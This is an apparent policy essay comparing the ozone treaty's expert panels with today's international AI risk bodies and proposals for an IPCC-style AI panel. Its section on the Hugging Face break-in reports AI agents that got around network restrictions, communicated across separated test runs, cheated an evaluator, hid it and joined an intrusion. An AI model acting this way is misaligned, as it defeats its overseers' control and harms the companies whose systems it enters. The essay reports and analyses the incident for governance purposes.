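| 2003 | Workable alternatives for all strawberry and tomato growing | Allowed almost 10,000 tonnes for US strawberries and tomatoes in 2005 |

The exemption for critical farm uses of methyl bromide was a response to opposition from American agriculture. It was much easier to get than the one for CFCs, which applied only if a use was critical for health, safety or the functioning of society. A government that wanted the methyl bromide exemption had to find that going without the chemical would cause a "significant market disruption", and it made this finding itself.

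The US government set aside the committee's 2003 conclusion by citing studies from particular growing sites. It also relied on economists at the University of California, Davis, whose work was partly funded by the California Strawberry Commission. They found that some growers would suffer and lose sales to competitors elsewhere. Economists who supported the phase-out found that society as a whole would be better off with it. Both findings could be true, but the wording of the exemption favoured the growers.

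When the other parties resisted, a US delegate warned them in November 2003 that a refusal "could shatter the fragile coalition within the United States" behind international agreements. Gareau interprets this as a threat to leave the treaty. The other parties reluctantly gave way.

The quantity they allowed for 2005, the year the ban took effect, was about 40% of what the United States used in 1991. By 2007 American exemptions had fallen to just over 5,000 tonnes, compared with 700 for the European Union, the next largest user. The American share of the world's exemptions rose from almost half in 2005 to over 90% in 2009, which suggests that other countries were giving theirs up much faster.

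Gareau concludes that the treaty worked for CFCs largely because a phase-out suited the biggest producers, and that industry takes over when the evidence is uncertain and a phase-out doesn't pay. The panel's defenders can reasonably reply that in 1997, when industry called the 75% estimate too optimistic and blamed American pressure for it, the committee told the parties that industry was protecting the status quo instead of developing alternatives. By 1998 the committee had said that no crop needed methyl bromide, and it was governments that then allowed the exemptions. Andersen and colleagues maintain that the panels still have their independence and integrity.

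That reply is more convincing for the later years than the earlier ones. In 1995 the committee was too divided to give the parties clear advice, and Gareau reports that some members still believed years later that there was no alternative for strawberries. This made it easier for the US government to choose other experts. Both sides also used the committee's poor reputation against it.

The case mostly supports Parson. Producers had nothing to gain from finding alternatives, so the third condition failed. Growers faced a legal deadline, which should have made them want help, but they could reasonably expect to gain more by lobbying for exemptions than by changing how they farmed. A limit with an easy exemption does much less to get experts to take part than one that companies expect to have to meet.

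### What the conflict-of-interest rules can do

The 2012 decision also contains TEAP's rules on conflicts of interest. Members serve as individuals and may not take instructions from governments, companies or anyone else. Every year they must disclose jobs, consultancies, shares, patents and research grants connected with the panel's work, and who pays for them to take part. They must report any significant change within 30 days.

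A member can withhold some information, for example to protect a trade secret, but they have to say so and stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics.

Under the rules, a conflict exists if a reasonable person would think an interest significantly impairs someone's objectivity or gives anyone an unfair advantage. A strong opinion isn't a conflict, and neither is a past job that can no longer affect the work. TEAP can exclude one of its own members from a topic by a three-quarters vote if talks with the member don't settle the matter, though it needs only two-thirds to dismiss someone altogether. Committee co-chairs can exclude ordinary members, who may appeal to TEAP.

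These rules would help against a member who secretly owned shares in a company that made a substitute. They would help less with a committee like the one on methyl bromide, where everyone knew who the producers' employees were. The rules don't bar company employees, and the panel could hardly exclude them without losing knowledge it needs. Under the rules, the people choosing members are supposed to balance perspectives and affiliations.

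Balance is the more important safeguard, but it requires knowledgeable people with opposing interests. In the 1990s TEAP recommended a smaller methyl bromide committee and wanted to consider whether its experts came from companies that sold alternatives. That was a sensible remedy for the committee, but no rule about its members could have stopped a government from ignoring its conclusions.

### Feedstocks and the figure of 0.5%

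In the feedstock problem, governments relied for about two decades on a TEAP estimate that was much too low, but there was no public fight of this kind.

In 1990 the parties urged countries to minimize emissions from feedstocks. They then asked the technology panel how large those emissions were. According to Reimann and colleagues, the panel answered in 1994 that well-designed and well-managed existing plants let about 0.5% of production escape. It also expected total feedstock emissions to fall by 2000.

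The estimate came at least partly from industry, according to Winn (2026) in *A regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery by years*. It seemed plausible because feedstock is worth money. Luke Western, who co-authored the study, told Winn that people assumed companies would not let much of it escape, since they "would essentially be leaking their profits".

The 0.5% figure may have given the parties a reason to keep exempting feedstocks from the treaty's limits. Researchers often describe it as the original reason for the exemption, but the parties were already discussing feedstock emissions in 1990, four years before the panel published the figure.

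The estimate had two weaknesses. It described well-run plants, but people later used it as if it described all plants. It also accompanied a forecast that feedstocks would become less important. In the early 1990s, carbon tetrachloride was mainly used to make CFC-11 and CFC-12, which were about to be phased out. But global use of ozone-depleting feedstocks grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. Part of the growth came from the treaty's own success, because manufacturers need carbon tetrachloride to make some of the newest replacements for HFCs.

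The correction began with scientists who measured the air. By 2010, countries were meant to have stopped all uses of carbon tetrachloride that release it, yet emissions stayed at tens of thousands of tonnes a year. A leak rate of 0.5% couldn't account for that much, even with old waste sites and by-products of plastics manufacturing added. In 2016 and 2018, two groups of researchers proposed higher losses. The 2022 scientific assessment put the leak rate at 4.3% for carbon tetrachloride and 2 to 4% for other feedstocks.

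The technology panel then revised its own figure. In its 2024 progress report it built up an estimate for the other feedstocks from the stages at which they can escape:

2.5% in production + 0.5% in distribution + 0.6% in conversion to the final product = 3.6%

That is about seven times the 1994 figure, which went without a serious challenge for roughly twenty years and took almost thirty to replace. Reimann and colleagues estimate that leaks at the higher rate would delay recovery by 7 years (range 6 to 11) compared with leaks of 0.5%. The delay would be well over 10 years if feedstock production kept growing at its recent pace until 2050. It would also be about 4 years longer if factories lost 26% of one halon they use as a feedstock. TEAP has discussed that rate, but Reimann and colleagues don't think the evidence supports it.

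The fluorocarbon industry has disputed parts of this. In EFCTC's *Emissions of ozone depleting substances used as feedstocks* (2026), the European producers' group makes several points:

- Much of the growth is in feedstocks that do relatively little harm per tonne. Weighted by ozone depletion potential, feedstock production was highest in 1993, and a later peak in 2022 was lower.
- The 3.6% is the middle of a wide range, from 1.5 to 6.1%.
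- The 2022 assessment relied partly on a solvent called 1,1,1-trichloroethane, which appeared to leak at a rate of 2%. Newer research suggests that up to 30% of the emissions attributed to it may come from the ocean.
- Companies in the European Union reported losing only 0.03% of their feedstock in 2024.

The first point is a useful correction, because growth in tonnes exaggerates the growth in harm. But Reimann and colleagues allow for the strength of each gas when they calculate the delay, so the correction doesn't change their result. The point about the ocean matters less than it seems. Taking 30% off the solvent's emissions would lower its leak rate from 2% to 1.4%, which is still almost three times the old assumption. TEAP worked out the 3.6% differently, and even the bottom of its range is three times the old figure.

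The European figure is the most interesting because, if it is anywhere near right, factories elsewhere could presumably get below 0.5% too, which would strengthen the case for requiring them to. But it comes from companies' own reports, and air measurements have repeatedly contradicted such reports. The European Union also accounts for less than 5% of the world's feedstock production and use, as EFCTC acknowledges, so its leak rate is weak evidence of the global average.

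Parson's argument helps explain why the mistake lasted so long. When TEAP said that an industry could give up a solvent, companies facing a legal deadline tried it and soon found out whether the panel was right. Nobody had a similar reason to check the leak rate for feedstock. Countries must report how much feedstock they produce and use, but the treaty doesn't limit how much escapes, so companies had little to gain from measuring their leaks carefully and reporting them to a panel.

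## The bodies that assess AI risk today

Governments get advice on AI risk from three international sources: a scientific panel at the United Nations, the International AI Safety Report, and a panel that helps the European Union enforce its AI law. The report grew out of a summit in 2023, and the two panels only started work in 2026.

The ozone panels answer written questions from governments that have a treaty to review. This section compares the AI bodies with those panels on who asks the questions, who writes the answers, who approves them, how fast they arrive, and who must act on them.

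### The UN panel and its members

Governments promised a scientific panel on AI in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted at a UN summit in 2024. The panel's legal basis is the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as Resolution 79/325, which governments adopted without a vote on August 26, 2025. It gives the panel a subject, the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military, but no list of questions like the ones the ozone parties draw up.

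The panel must publish a summary report every year and can add shorter "thematic briefs" whenever it thinks they are needed, so it mostly chooses its own questions. Governments could change this. They discuss AI every year at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the panel presents its annual report. In its first report, the panel wrote that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States" (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

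The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed 40 members for the UN's independent AI panel from more than 2,600 applicants, according to Digital Watch's *Independent UN AI panel formed to guide evidence-based global governance*. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the Associated Press.

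The UN panel's members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. The 2022 ozone assessment involved almost six times as many scientists from only 30 countries. The UN panel is therefore more representative, but it has few specialists on any one subject and has to cover topics ranging from computer security to child development.

The UN General Assembly also required one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The first two are Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

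No government or company has to act on what the panel writes. The panel can't set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy, according to Global Issues' *Putting humans at the centre* (2026). Its reports inform the Global Dialogue and will feed into a 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, but neither the Dialogue nor the Compact is a treaty with limits that governments could tighten.

### Who controls the panel

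Governments negotiating the resolution disagreed about how much influence they should have over the panel. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted a limited way for governments to guide the panel's administration and governance, and more say in nominating its experts. Global North countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

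This is one side's account, but the outcome is consistent with it. Governments don't choose the panel's topics, and its findings "are not subject to UN review or approval", according to the press release for its first brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). The main power governments kept is over who sits on the panel.

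That separates the experts from governments more than the ozone treaty does, since the parties to that treaty write the questions. The separation protects the panel from the kind of dispute that has delayed the IPCC, but governments may feel no responsibility for the answers. Oweke thinks a body like this can lose its credibility when governments interfere or its relevance when they have no part in it.

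Oweke also criticizes the resolution for leaving the rules of procedure open. The IPCC and the equivalent body for biodiversity each have a plenary of member states that decides how the experts handle conflicts of interest, prepare and approve reports, and make decisions. The UN panel has no such plenary, and governments didn't specify how its rules should be set. They couldn't agree on detailed principles, so they settled for a vague text. By contrast, the rules of the ozone treaty's technology panel (TEAP) even specify the majority needed to dismiss a member.

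Governments agreed more readily that the panel should be independent of technology companies. Yet four of its 40 members work mainly for large US technology companies. TEAP's history suggests this isn't necessarily a mistake, because company engineers knew things nobody else did. But TEAP worked best when members with opposing commercial interests could check each other, and employees of a few similar firms are less likely to do that. Still, four members out of 40 could hardly steer the panel alone.

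All members of the UN Scientific Panel on AI promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. This helps against direct pressure, but a member's job can give them a stake in a finding even if nobody instructs them. A week after the panel's first report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had left open what its independence means and how it secures that independence.

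The panel's donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund. According to Oweke, governments did not want to put the secretariat in the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and wanted to draw on several UN agencies. That office nevertheless coordinates the secretariat, with help from other agencies. United Nations University staff helped with drafting and editing, and they answer to the panel on content.

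This is all normal for a scientific assessment. US government agencies help fund the ozone assessments and employ some of their leaders. But the ozone panels have had more than 30 years to show that they will report unwelcome results, and the UN panel has yet to earn the same trust.

### The first report

The UN panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on July 1. In between, its members met in person for three days and held more than 60 online meetings. A major ozone assessment takes about two years to write.

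The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI hurried to finish its *Preliminary Report* before the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on July 6 and 7. Delegates had five days to read the 58-page report, which covers seven areas, including the economy, security, human rights and child safety. The next annual report is due in time for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's web page for the *Preliminary Report*.

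The panel warns mainly that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern them. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be very hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, from laws to companies' own codes, but hardly anyone measures whether they work.

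This leads to what the panel calls an evidence dilemma. Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, those decisions may come too late to help. Ozone negotiators faced a similar dilemma in 1987, but they had a forecast that most governments had accepted.

The panel also found that AI development is highly concentrated. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI computing clusters, and China has 15%. Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. On safety, the panel wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that there is growing evidence of AI agents violating instructions. (An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision.)

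Some of the figures went out of date quickly. In November, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, though it used tools. Scores that become outdated this fast are of limited use in an annual report, but the finding that models improve too quickly for the tests has held up well.

The speed of the work probably also weakened the analysis. The panel contrasts a fall of roughly 15% in the relative employment of young US workers in jobs exposed to AI with Danish data showing almost no effect, and concludes that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. That may be true, but the two studies also differ in method. The American researchers looked at young workers in particular occupations, while the Danish study compared workers by their use of chatbots. The Ozone Trends Panel spent much of its time finding out whether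 apparent disagreements like this were real or came from the instruments. It's hard to see how 40 people could have done that across seven areas in three months.

The members approved the report themselves, by "broad consensus", and noted that individual members may not endorse every point. Approving it this way makes it easier to finish on time, but readers can't tell from the consensus statement which points a particular member rejected, whereas TEAP's committees have to report minority views.

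The panel said it could not draw confident conclusions about whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies, how it will affect employment, or how much it increases the risk of a deliberately created pandemic. Governments want answers to these questions, and a broad report is probably not the best way to get them.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, was much narrower. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reported an intrusion into its systems. Five days later, on July 21, OpenAI confirmed that its own agents were responsible, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. The panel published its assessment two months later, on September 21.

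OpenAI had been training and testing the agents on cybersecurity tasks. Between May and July, the agents got around network restrictions, communicated between test runs that were meant to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of both companies' systems. No human directed the individual steps. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main motive was to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

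Bengio said that three conditions for losing control of AI had come together in a real system outside the laboratory: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

The panel said the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It is more worried about how developers train agents. Under today's methods, an agent can develop its own goals, knowingly break safety rules and hide what it has done. More capable agents could also get better at finding loopholes. The panel concluded that stopping this incident doesn't guarantee that people can control such agents. It didn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when one might happen.

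The panel drew on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. It doesn't seem to have gathered new evidence from the systems involved. METR was independent, but OpenAI had engaged it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* points out that METR's review covered specific questions and was not a full investigation of the causes. The panel therefore depended heavily on the access one company had chosen to give.

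The brief also had less review than a major assessment would get. The panel published it as an "advance unedited version" and promised updates. Before any briefs had appeared, Oweke warned that they would get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. Less review seems reasonable in exchange for a fast answer, as long as readers know about it and the panel corrects mistakes.

The most detailed criticism came from Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They ask why the panel chose this case and why it treated the break-in as a new problem of AI agents, when it could be a familiar failure of secure design and company oversight. In their view, the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. The company gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced its norms weakly, so harmful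 shortcuts were the logical route.

They also accuse the panel of treating agents' text as evidence of a mind, and of favouring technical remedies over making companies pay for the damage. The panel did discuss civil liability, but noted difficulties such as proving causation and covering losses too large for one firm to pay.

The two explanations are more compatible than the criticism suggests, because OpenAI can be responsible for poor security and also have trained agents that pursue goals it didn't intend. The agents' actions, such as getting past network limits, are on record whatever one thinks about machine minds. The criticism is stronger where the panel writes about motives. The panel noted that words like "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, but elsewhere it wrote that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward so that the group would benefit.

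The objection to the choice of case matters most for a comparison with the ozone panels. The parties asked the Scientific Assessment Panel (SAP) to investigate the unexpected CFC-11 emissions, so nobody could accuse the scientists of picking a case to suit their views. The UN panel chose its own question, and one of its co-chairs was already well known for warning about loss of control. A request from governments would have protected the panel from this suspicion.

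Even so, this is the closest AI risk assessment has come to a quick expert answer to a narrow question, and it was faster than any comparable answer from the ozone panels. The SAP's special report on CFC-11 came out three years after the first evidence became public. TEAP and the SAP usually take most of a year to answer a request about HFC-23.

No one had to respond to the UN panel's brief. The panel made no recommendations, but reviewed practices from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for decision-makers, including incident reporting and independent scrutiny. It also noted that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. Two days later, Bengio attended a UN Security Council meeting on AI. An ozone report goes to an annual meeting where the parties can change binding limits, but the brief had no such meeting to go to.

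### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which is older than the UN panel. At the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments backed a report on the state of the science of advanced AI. An interim version came out in May 2024, before the next summit in Seoul. The first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris, and the second in February 2026, before one in New Delhi.

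About 100 experts worked on each full edition. A core group of writers drafts the chapters, and the British government provides the secretariat. An advisory panel has members from about 30 countries and from bodies including the United Nations and the European Union. These government nominees comment on drafts but do not approve the text line by line, and the independent experts have full discretion over the content.

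This arrangement gives governments a larger role than they have in the UN panel's reports, but a much smaller one than in the IPCC's. It's unclear how much a government commits to by taking part. *Time* magazine reported that the United States supported the first edition but declined to back the second. The experts published it anyway, which they could hardly have done under IPCC rules.

Governments set the overall subject, which is the capabilities of general-purpose AI, its risks and ways to manage them, but they don't supply detailed questions. The 2026 edition concentrates on emerging risks from the most capable systems and leaves more of the social and economic questions to others, so it is narrower than the UN panel's report.

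The International AI Safety Report has been fairly open about disagreement. Its 2025 edition reported that some experts consider a loss of control over AI implausible, some consider it likely, and others think it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Readers planning for the worst case can therefore see that some experts think it is likely. *Discerning Experts* recommends roughly this way of reporting disagreement to assessment authors.

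An annual edition is fast for an international assessment but slow for AI. The writers finished the 2025 edition on December 5, 2024. Before it came out the following month, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored much higher than earlier models on several hard reasoning tests. Bengio added a note to explain that the report didn't take these results into account and that risks might be higher than it suggested.

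The team then began publishing shorter "key updates" between editions. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, including developers' decisions to release models with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. The second, in November 2025, covered technical safeguards and risk management. The ozone parties also get short updates, but they request them, while the AI team decides for itself which changes are important enough to report.

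The report can be useful even when nobody has asked a specific question. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) summarizes a February 2026 session in New Delhi where Bengio named autonomous agents as a key emerging risk, especially agents that can work for long periods, use credentials and the internet, and interact with each other. Five months later, Hugging Face reported a break-in by agents that had done much of this. But neither governments nor OpenAI had to act on the warning.

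The overlap with the UN panel makes its agreement with the International AI Safety Report weaker confirmation than it looks. The panel's account of the evidence dilemma, for example, cites the report. Bengio also sits on the European Union's panel. Ozone scientists have the same problem, but they can check one another's work against measurements that several groups make separately.

### The European Union's panel

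The third body is a scientific panel, established under Article 68 of the EU's AI Act to support enforcement. The act, which entered into force in August 2024, puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever the companies are based. The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed the panel's 60 members on June 1, 2026, for renewable two-year terms.

That was 22 months after the law took effect. The Commission published detailed rules for the panel in March 2025 and invited applications that June. A permanent panel can answer questions quickly, but setting one up can take as long as writing an ozone assessment.

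Most of the members are academics, and no more than three come from any one country. Members can't work for or contract with a company that provides such models, and their declarations of interest are public, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. These rules are stricter than TEAP's, which let company employees take part if they disclose their interests. The stricter rules make it harder for a company to influence the advice, but they also keep out many of the people who know how the newest models work.

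Most of the panel's questions come from national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. In its call for members, the European Commission (2025) listed tasks such as developing ways to evaluate models and advising on which models carry "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of such models have extra duties, including testing them and reporting serious incidents.

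The panel can also act without being asked. Under Article 90 of the Act, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect one of two things:

- A model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at the level of the European Union.
- A model meets the conditions for systemic risk, even if the Commission has not yet classified it that way.

The panel must give its reasons and describe the relevant facts. The Commission can then demand documents from the company, evaluate the model itself, or require the company to reduce the risk. In serious cases it can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. It can also fine companies. Under the Act's timetable, these enforcement powers began in August 2026. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from the company that the panel needs for its own work.

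The ozone parties have a standing invitation to their panels to raise matters that nobody asked about. A qualified alert has more force than a warning raised that way, because it goes to the Commission, which has legal powers over particular companies. But the Commission doesn't have to use those powers, just as the ozone parties don't have to act on a warning.

The panel doesn't have much of a record to judge yet. On October 9, 2026, it held a special meeting about incidents in which people lost control of models. It also discussed recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI, and whether people can still monitor what models are doing. The Commission's public account of the panel's work, updated in early November, mentions no qualified alerts. Members have signed confidentiality declarations, so they may be giving useful advice in private. Outsiders can't check this,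 whereas anyone can read what the ozone panels told the parties.

The EU panel is still the nearest of the three to the ozone panels. It advises a regulator that has decisions to make, and the law gives its technical judgments practical consequences. The AI Act also has something like the ozone treaty's adjustments. As technology develops, the Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

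Ozone assessments mainly help governments decide whether to change the rules, while the EU panel mainly helps a regulator apply existing ones. The AI Act covers only the EU market, so a company could keep a dangerous model out of Europe and go on using it elsewhere. Models can also cause harm before release, as in the Hugging Face break-in, which involved agents still in training and testing.

The table compares the three bodies with the SAP, using its 2022 assessment for the numbers.

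| | UN AI Panel | International AI Safety Report | EU scientific panel | Scientific Assessment Panel (ozone) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks? | Mostly the panel itself, within a broad mandate | Governments set the subject; the writers choose the details | The AI Office and national authorities; the panel can also send alerts | The parties, in written terms of reference |
| Who writes? | 40 experts from 37 countries | About 100 experts, with Bengio as chair | 60 experts with no job or contract at a model provider | About 230 scientists, including reviewers |
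| Who approves? | The panel | The independent experts, after comments from government nominees | The panel adopts its own alerts | 74 authors, editors, reviewers and other experts |
| How fast? | Every year; two months for the first brief | Every year, with shorter updates | No fixed schedule | Every four years; short updates within a year |
| Who must act? | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody, but the Commission can use legal powers against companies | The parties must review the treaty's limits but don't have to change them |

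## A small expert panel or an IPCC-scale body for AI

Most proposals for an international assessment of AI risk date from 2023 to 2025, before the UN and EU panels started work. Nearly all mention the IPCC, but they differ on which of its features to copy. The main dispute is whether governments should approve the findings, only ask the questions, or stay out of the process.

### Proposals modelled on the IPCC

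Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, published the best-known proposal in the Financial Times two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit. In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023), they argued that lawmakers didn't yet understand what AI could do or how fast it was improving, and needed an impartial account before they regulated it. Their International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS) would collect existing research, as the IPCC does, and leave policy to governments. Suleyman and Schmidt expected the panel to be cheap because its scope was narrow, and hoped it would get companies used to sharing information before any law required it.

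Eight days later, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) published a list of design principles in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. Their co-authors included Schmidt and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The group wanted the panel to draw on experts from companies, protect trade secrets, and start with fact-finding alone.

Despite the comparison with the IPCC, this plan leaves out the IPCC's most distinctive feature, the role of diplomats in running it. Scientists would run IPAIS, and one of its principles is to minimize "entanglement with politics". In this respect it would be closer to an ozone panel, except that it would evaluate AI on its own initiative instead of answering governments' questions. Some of its supporters had an interest in the outcome, since they ran companies that the panel would study but could not regulate.

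Other proposals would involve governments more closely. In the magazine Noema, Mulgan and Siddarth describe a Global AI Observatory that would work closely with governments but much faster than the IPCC. Its role would go well beyond assessment. It would keep a database of AI incidents and a register of important systems, and could draft model laws.

The argument for involving governments is that people are more likely to use findings they helped to produce. In *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, a study for the Center for Global Development, Hughes (2025) applies this argument to a planned panel on drug-resistant infections and concludes that those who have to act on the findings need to take part in the assessment.

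The IPCC's approach also has scientific appeal. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), participants at a workshop liked how it compares risk models built independently by different groups. But a similar body for AI would face pressure from developers with strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to understate the risks of their systems. Protecting the body from that pressure while keeping participation broad is as much a political problem as a technical one.

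### Splitting the work between two bodies

In August 2024 the Carnegie Endowment published the most detailed proposal, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, by Pouget, Dennis and colleagues. They argue that no single institution can do everything governments want. Including every country slows the work. Covering every topic makes a report less coherent and gives governments more to argue about. Relying on peer-reviewed research keeps standards high, but it excludes the newest information, which companies hold.

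Their solution is to give the tasks to two bodies:

- The United Nations would produce a broad report on the risks and benefits of AI every few years. Governments would help to write it, roughly as they do at the IPCC.
- A separate international body would report at least once a year on the risks of advanced AI alone. Independent academics would have editorial control, and governments would do little more than endorse the list of questions.

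Pouget and colleagues considered three possible hosts for the annual report: the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy countries), and the International Science Council, which links national scientific bodies. They found none ideal and suggested that Britain continue its existing report in the meantime.

Pouget and colleagues also looked at a body that resembles the ozone panels, the UN committee on the effects of atomic radiation (UNSCEAR). Governments supply data to UNSCEAR, commission reports and comment on drafts, but don't approve them. They thought this lighter government involvement would work less well for AI. They note that radiation science is fairly stable and that the committee avoids economic benefits and safety standards. It also has scientists from only 31 countries.

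In 2025 the UN set up an annual report that doesn't need government approval, which is almost the opposite of what Pouget and colleagues recommended. They had warned that a UN process led only by scientists could weaken the content on AI risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. It's too early to say whether they were right, but the UN report already clearly overlaps with the International AI Safety Report, and no body produces an assessment that governments approve.

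The slow report in their plan might arrive too late to matter. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website, supports the two-track approach but calls time the biggest challenge. It says the IPCC took nearly a decade to launch and another two years to produce its first report.

### The case for the ozone model

Nobody seems to have argued at length for using the ozone panels as a model for AI. The closest anyone has come is *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, including Bengio and researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They propose a Commission on Frontier AI to build expert consensus, and list the ozone treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel (SAP) as a possible model alongside the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart. They don't discuss how the three differ, but they doubt that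 a commission with broad political representation could reach a scientific consensus, and suggest that the pace of AI may call for nimbler, less formal advisory panels.

Other writers on AI cite the ozone treaty without discussing its panels. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) draws lessons from the treaty about scientific consensus, substitutes and money for developing countries. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) treats the phase-out of CFCs as a precedent for an international body that would halt unchecked development of advanced AI.

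Still, the ozone record supports a reasonable case for the panels. One reason is that governments write the panels' questions but can't edit the answers. Because they wrote the questions, they can't easily dismiss the answers as irrelevant. If the technology panel (TEAP) had needed governments' consensus to call the HFC-23 gap unexplained, any country with doubtful reports could have held up that finding.

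An ozone panel can also return to a narrow question, as with HFC-23, and the parties can reword the question as they learn more. This would be difficult for a body that has to agree on a broad outline before it starts.

Every proposal for an AI panel has to decide what role to give company experts, and separate panels for science and technology could help. Governments could keep developers' employees off the panel that judges how dangerous a model is, but include them on the one that judges which safeguards work and what they cost. The methyl bromide case suggests that company experts would help the second panel honestly only if their companies expected to need the safeguards.

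Finally, a small panel suits a field with little research to assess. Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that relatively little scientific work existed on the risks of advanced AI, while the IPCC's latest report on physical science drew on 14,000 papers. They also thought that a body with government-nominated experts would be more exposed to politics in AI than in climate science, because AI has no comparably established discipline to limit political influence. Research on AI risk has grown since then, so this argument is weaker now.

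Two objections are serious. Governments can get a clear answer to their own question and still not act on it, as with HFC-23. Grundmann, who has criticized using ozone as a model for climate policy, disputes the assumption that policymakers need scientists to speak with "one voice". If Grundmann is right, the choice between a small panel and a large one matters less than advocates of either believe.

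### What government approval costs

Special reports are the closest the IPCC comes to answering a specific question. At the Paris climate conference in December 2015, governments asked it for one on 1.5°C of warming. IPCC members approved an outline in October 2016, received the final draft in June 2018, and approved the summary in October 2018.

The whole process took 34 months. The outline was agreed after ten months, choosing authors, writing and expert review took another 20, and the final government review and approval took about four. Dropping government approval would therefore have saved some time, but much less than the contrast with a "fast" expert panel suggests. The major ozone assessments take about two years even without government approval. A narrow question probably shortens an assessment more than skipping that approval does.

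The more serious drawback of approval by consensus is that one government can block a sentence. Scientists, however, can veto any change that doesn't reflect the scientific consensus, as *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) explains. (NeurIPS is a large AI research conference.) So governments can't make an IPCC summary contradict the science, but they can leave out inconvenient findings, as they did in 2014. For AI risk, where much of the important evidence may concern particular companies and countries, an omission could be nearly as damaging as an error.

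A vote could reduce this problem. In April 2025, while governments were negotiating the UN panel, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) published *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* through Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. Their plan has three levels:

1. Four working groups, each with 15 to 20 experts, write reports every six months, and shorter ones on urgent topics.
2. An expert committee of 15 to 20 people with no direct ties to industry or government combines these into an annual report.
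3. A council of 40 governments reviews the annual report. It can change the wording only by a two-thirds vote, but any member can add a footnote of dissent.

If all 40 governments vote, an amendment needs 27 votes, so any 14 can protect the experts' wording. A lone objector couldn't block the text, but a footnote would record who disagreed and about what. If the council can't reach consensus, approving the whole report also takes a two-thirds vote, so 14 governments could reject it.

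### What government approval buys

Government approval is supposed to make findings harder to disown, and in climate negotiations it usually does. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, a UN University brief by Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), describes a case where it didn't. More than 400 experts worked on an international assessment of agriculture between 2005 and 2008, and their reports criticized industrial farming. The United States, Canada and Australia rejected the result, even though governments had met to approve that assessment too.

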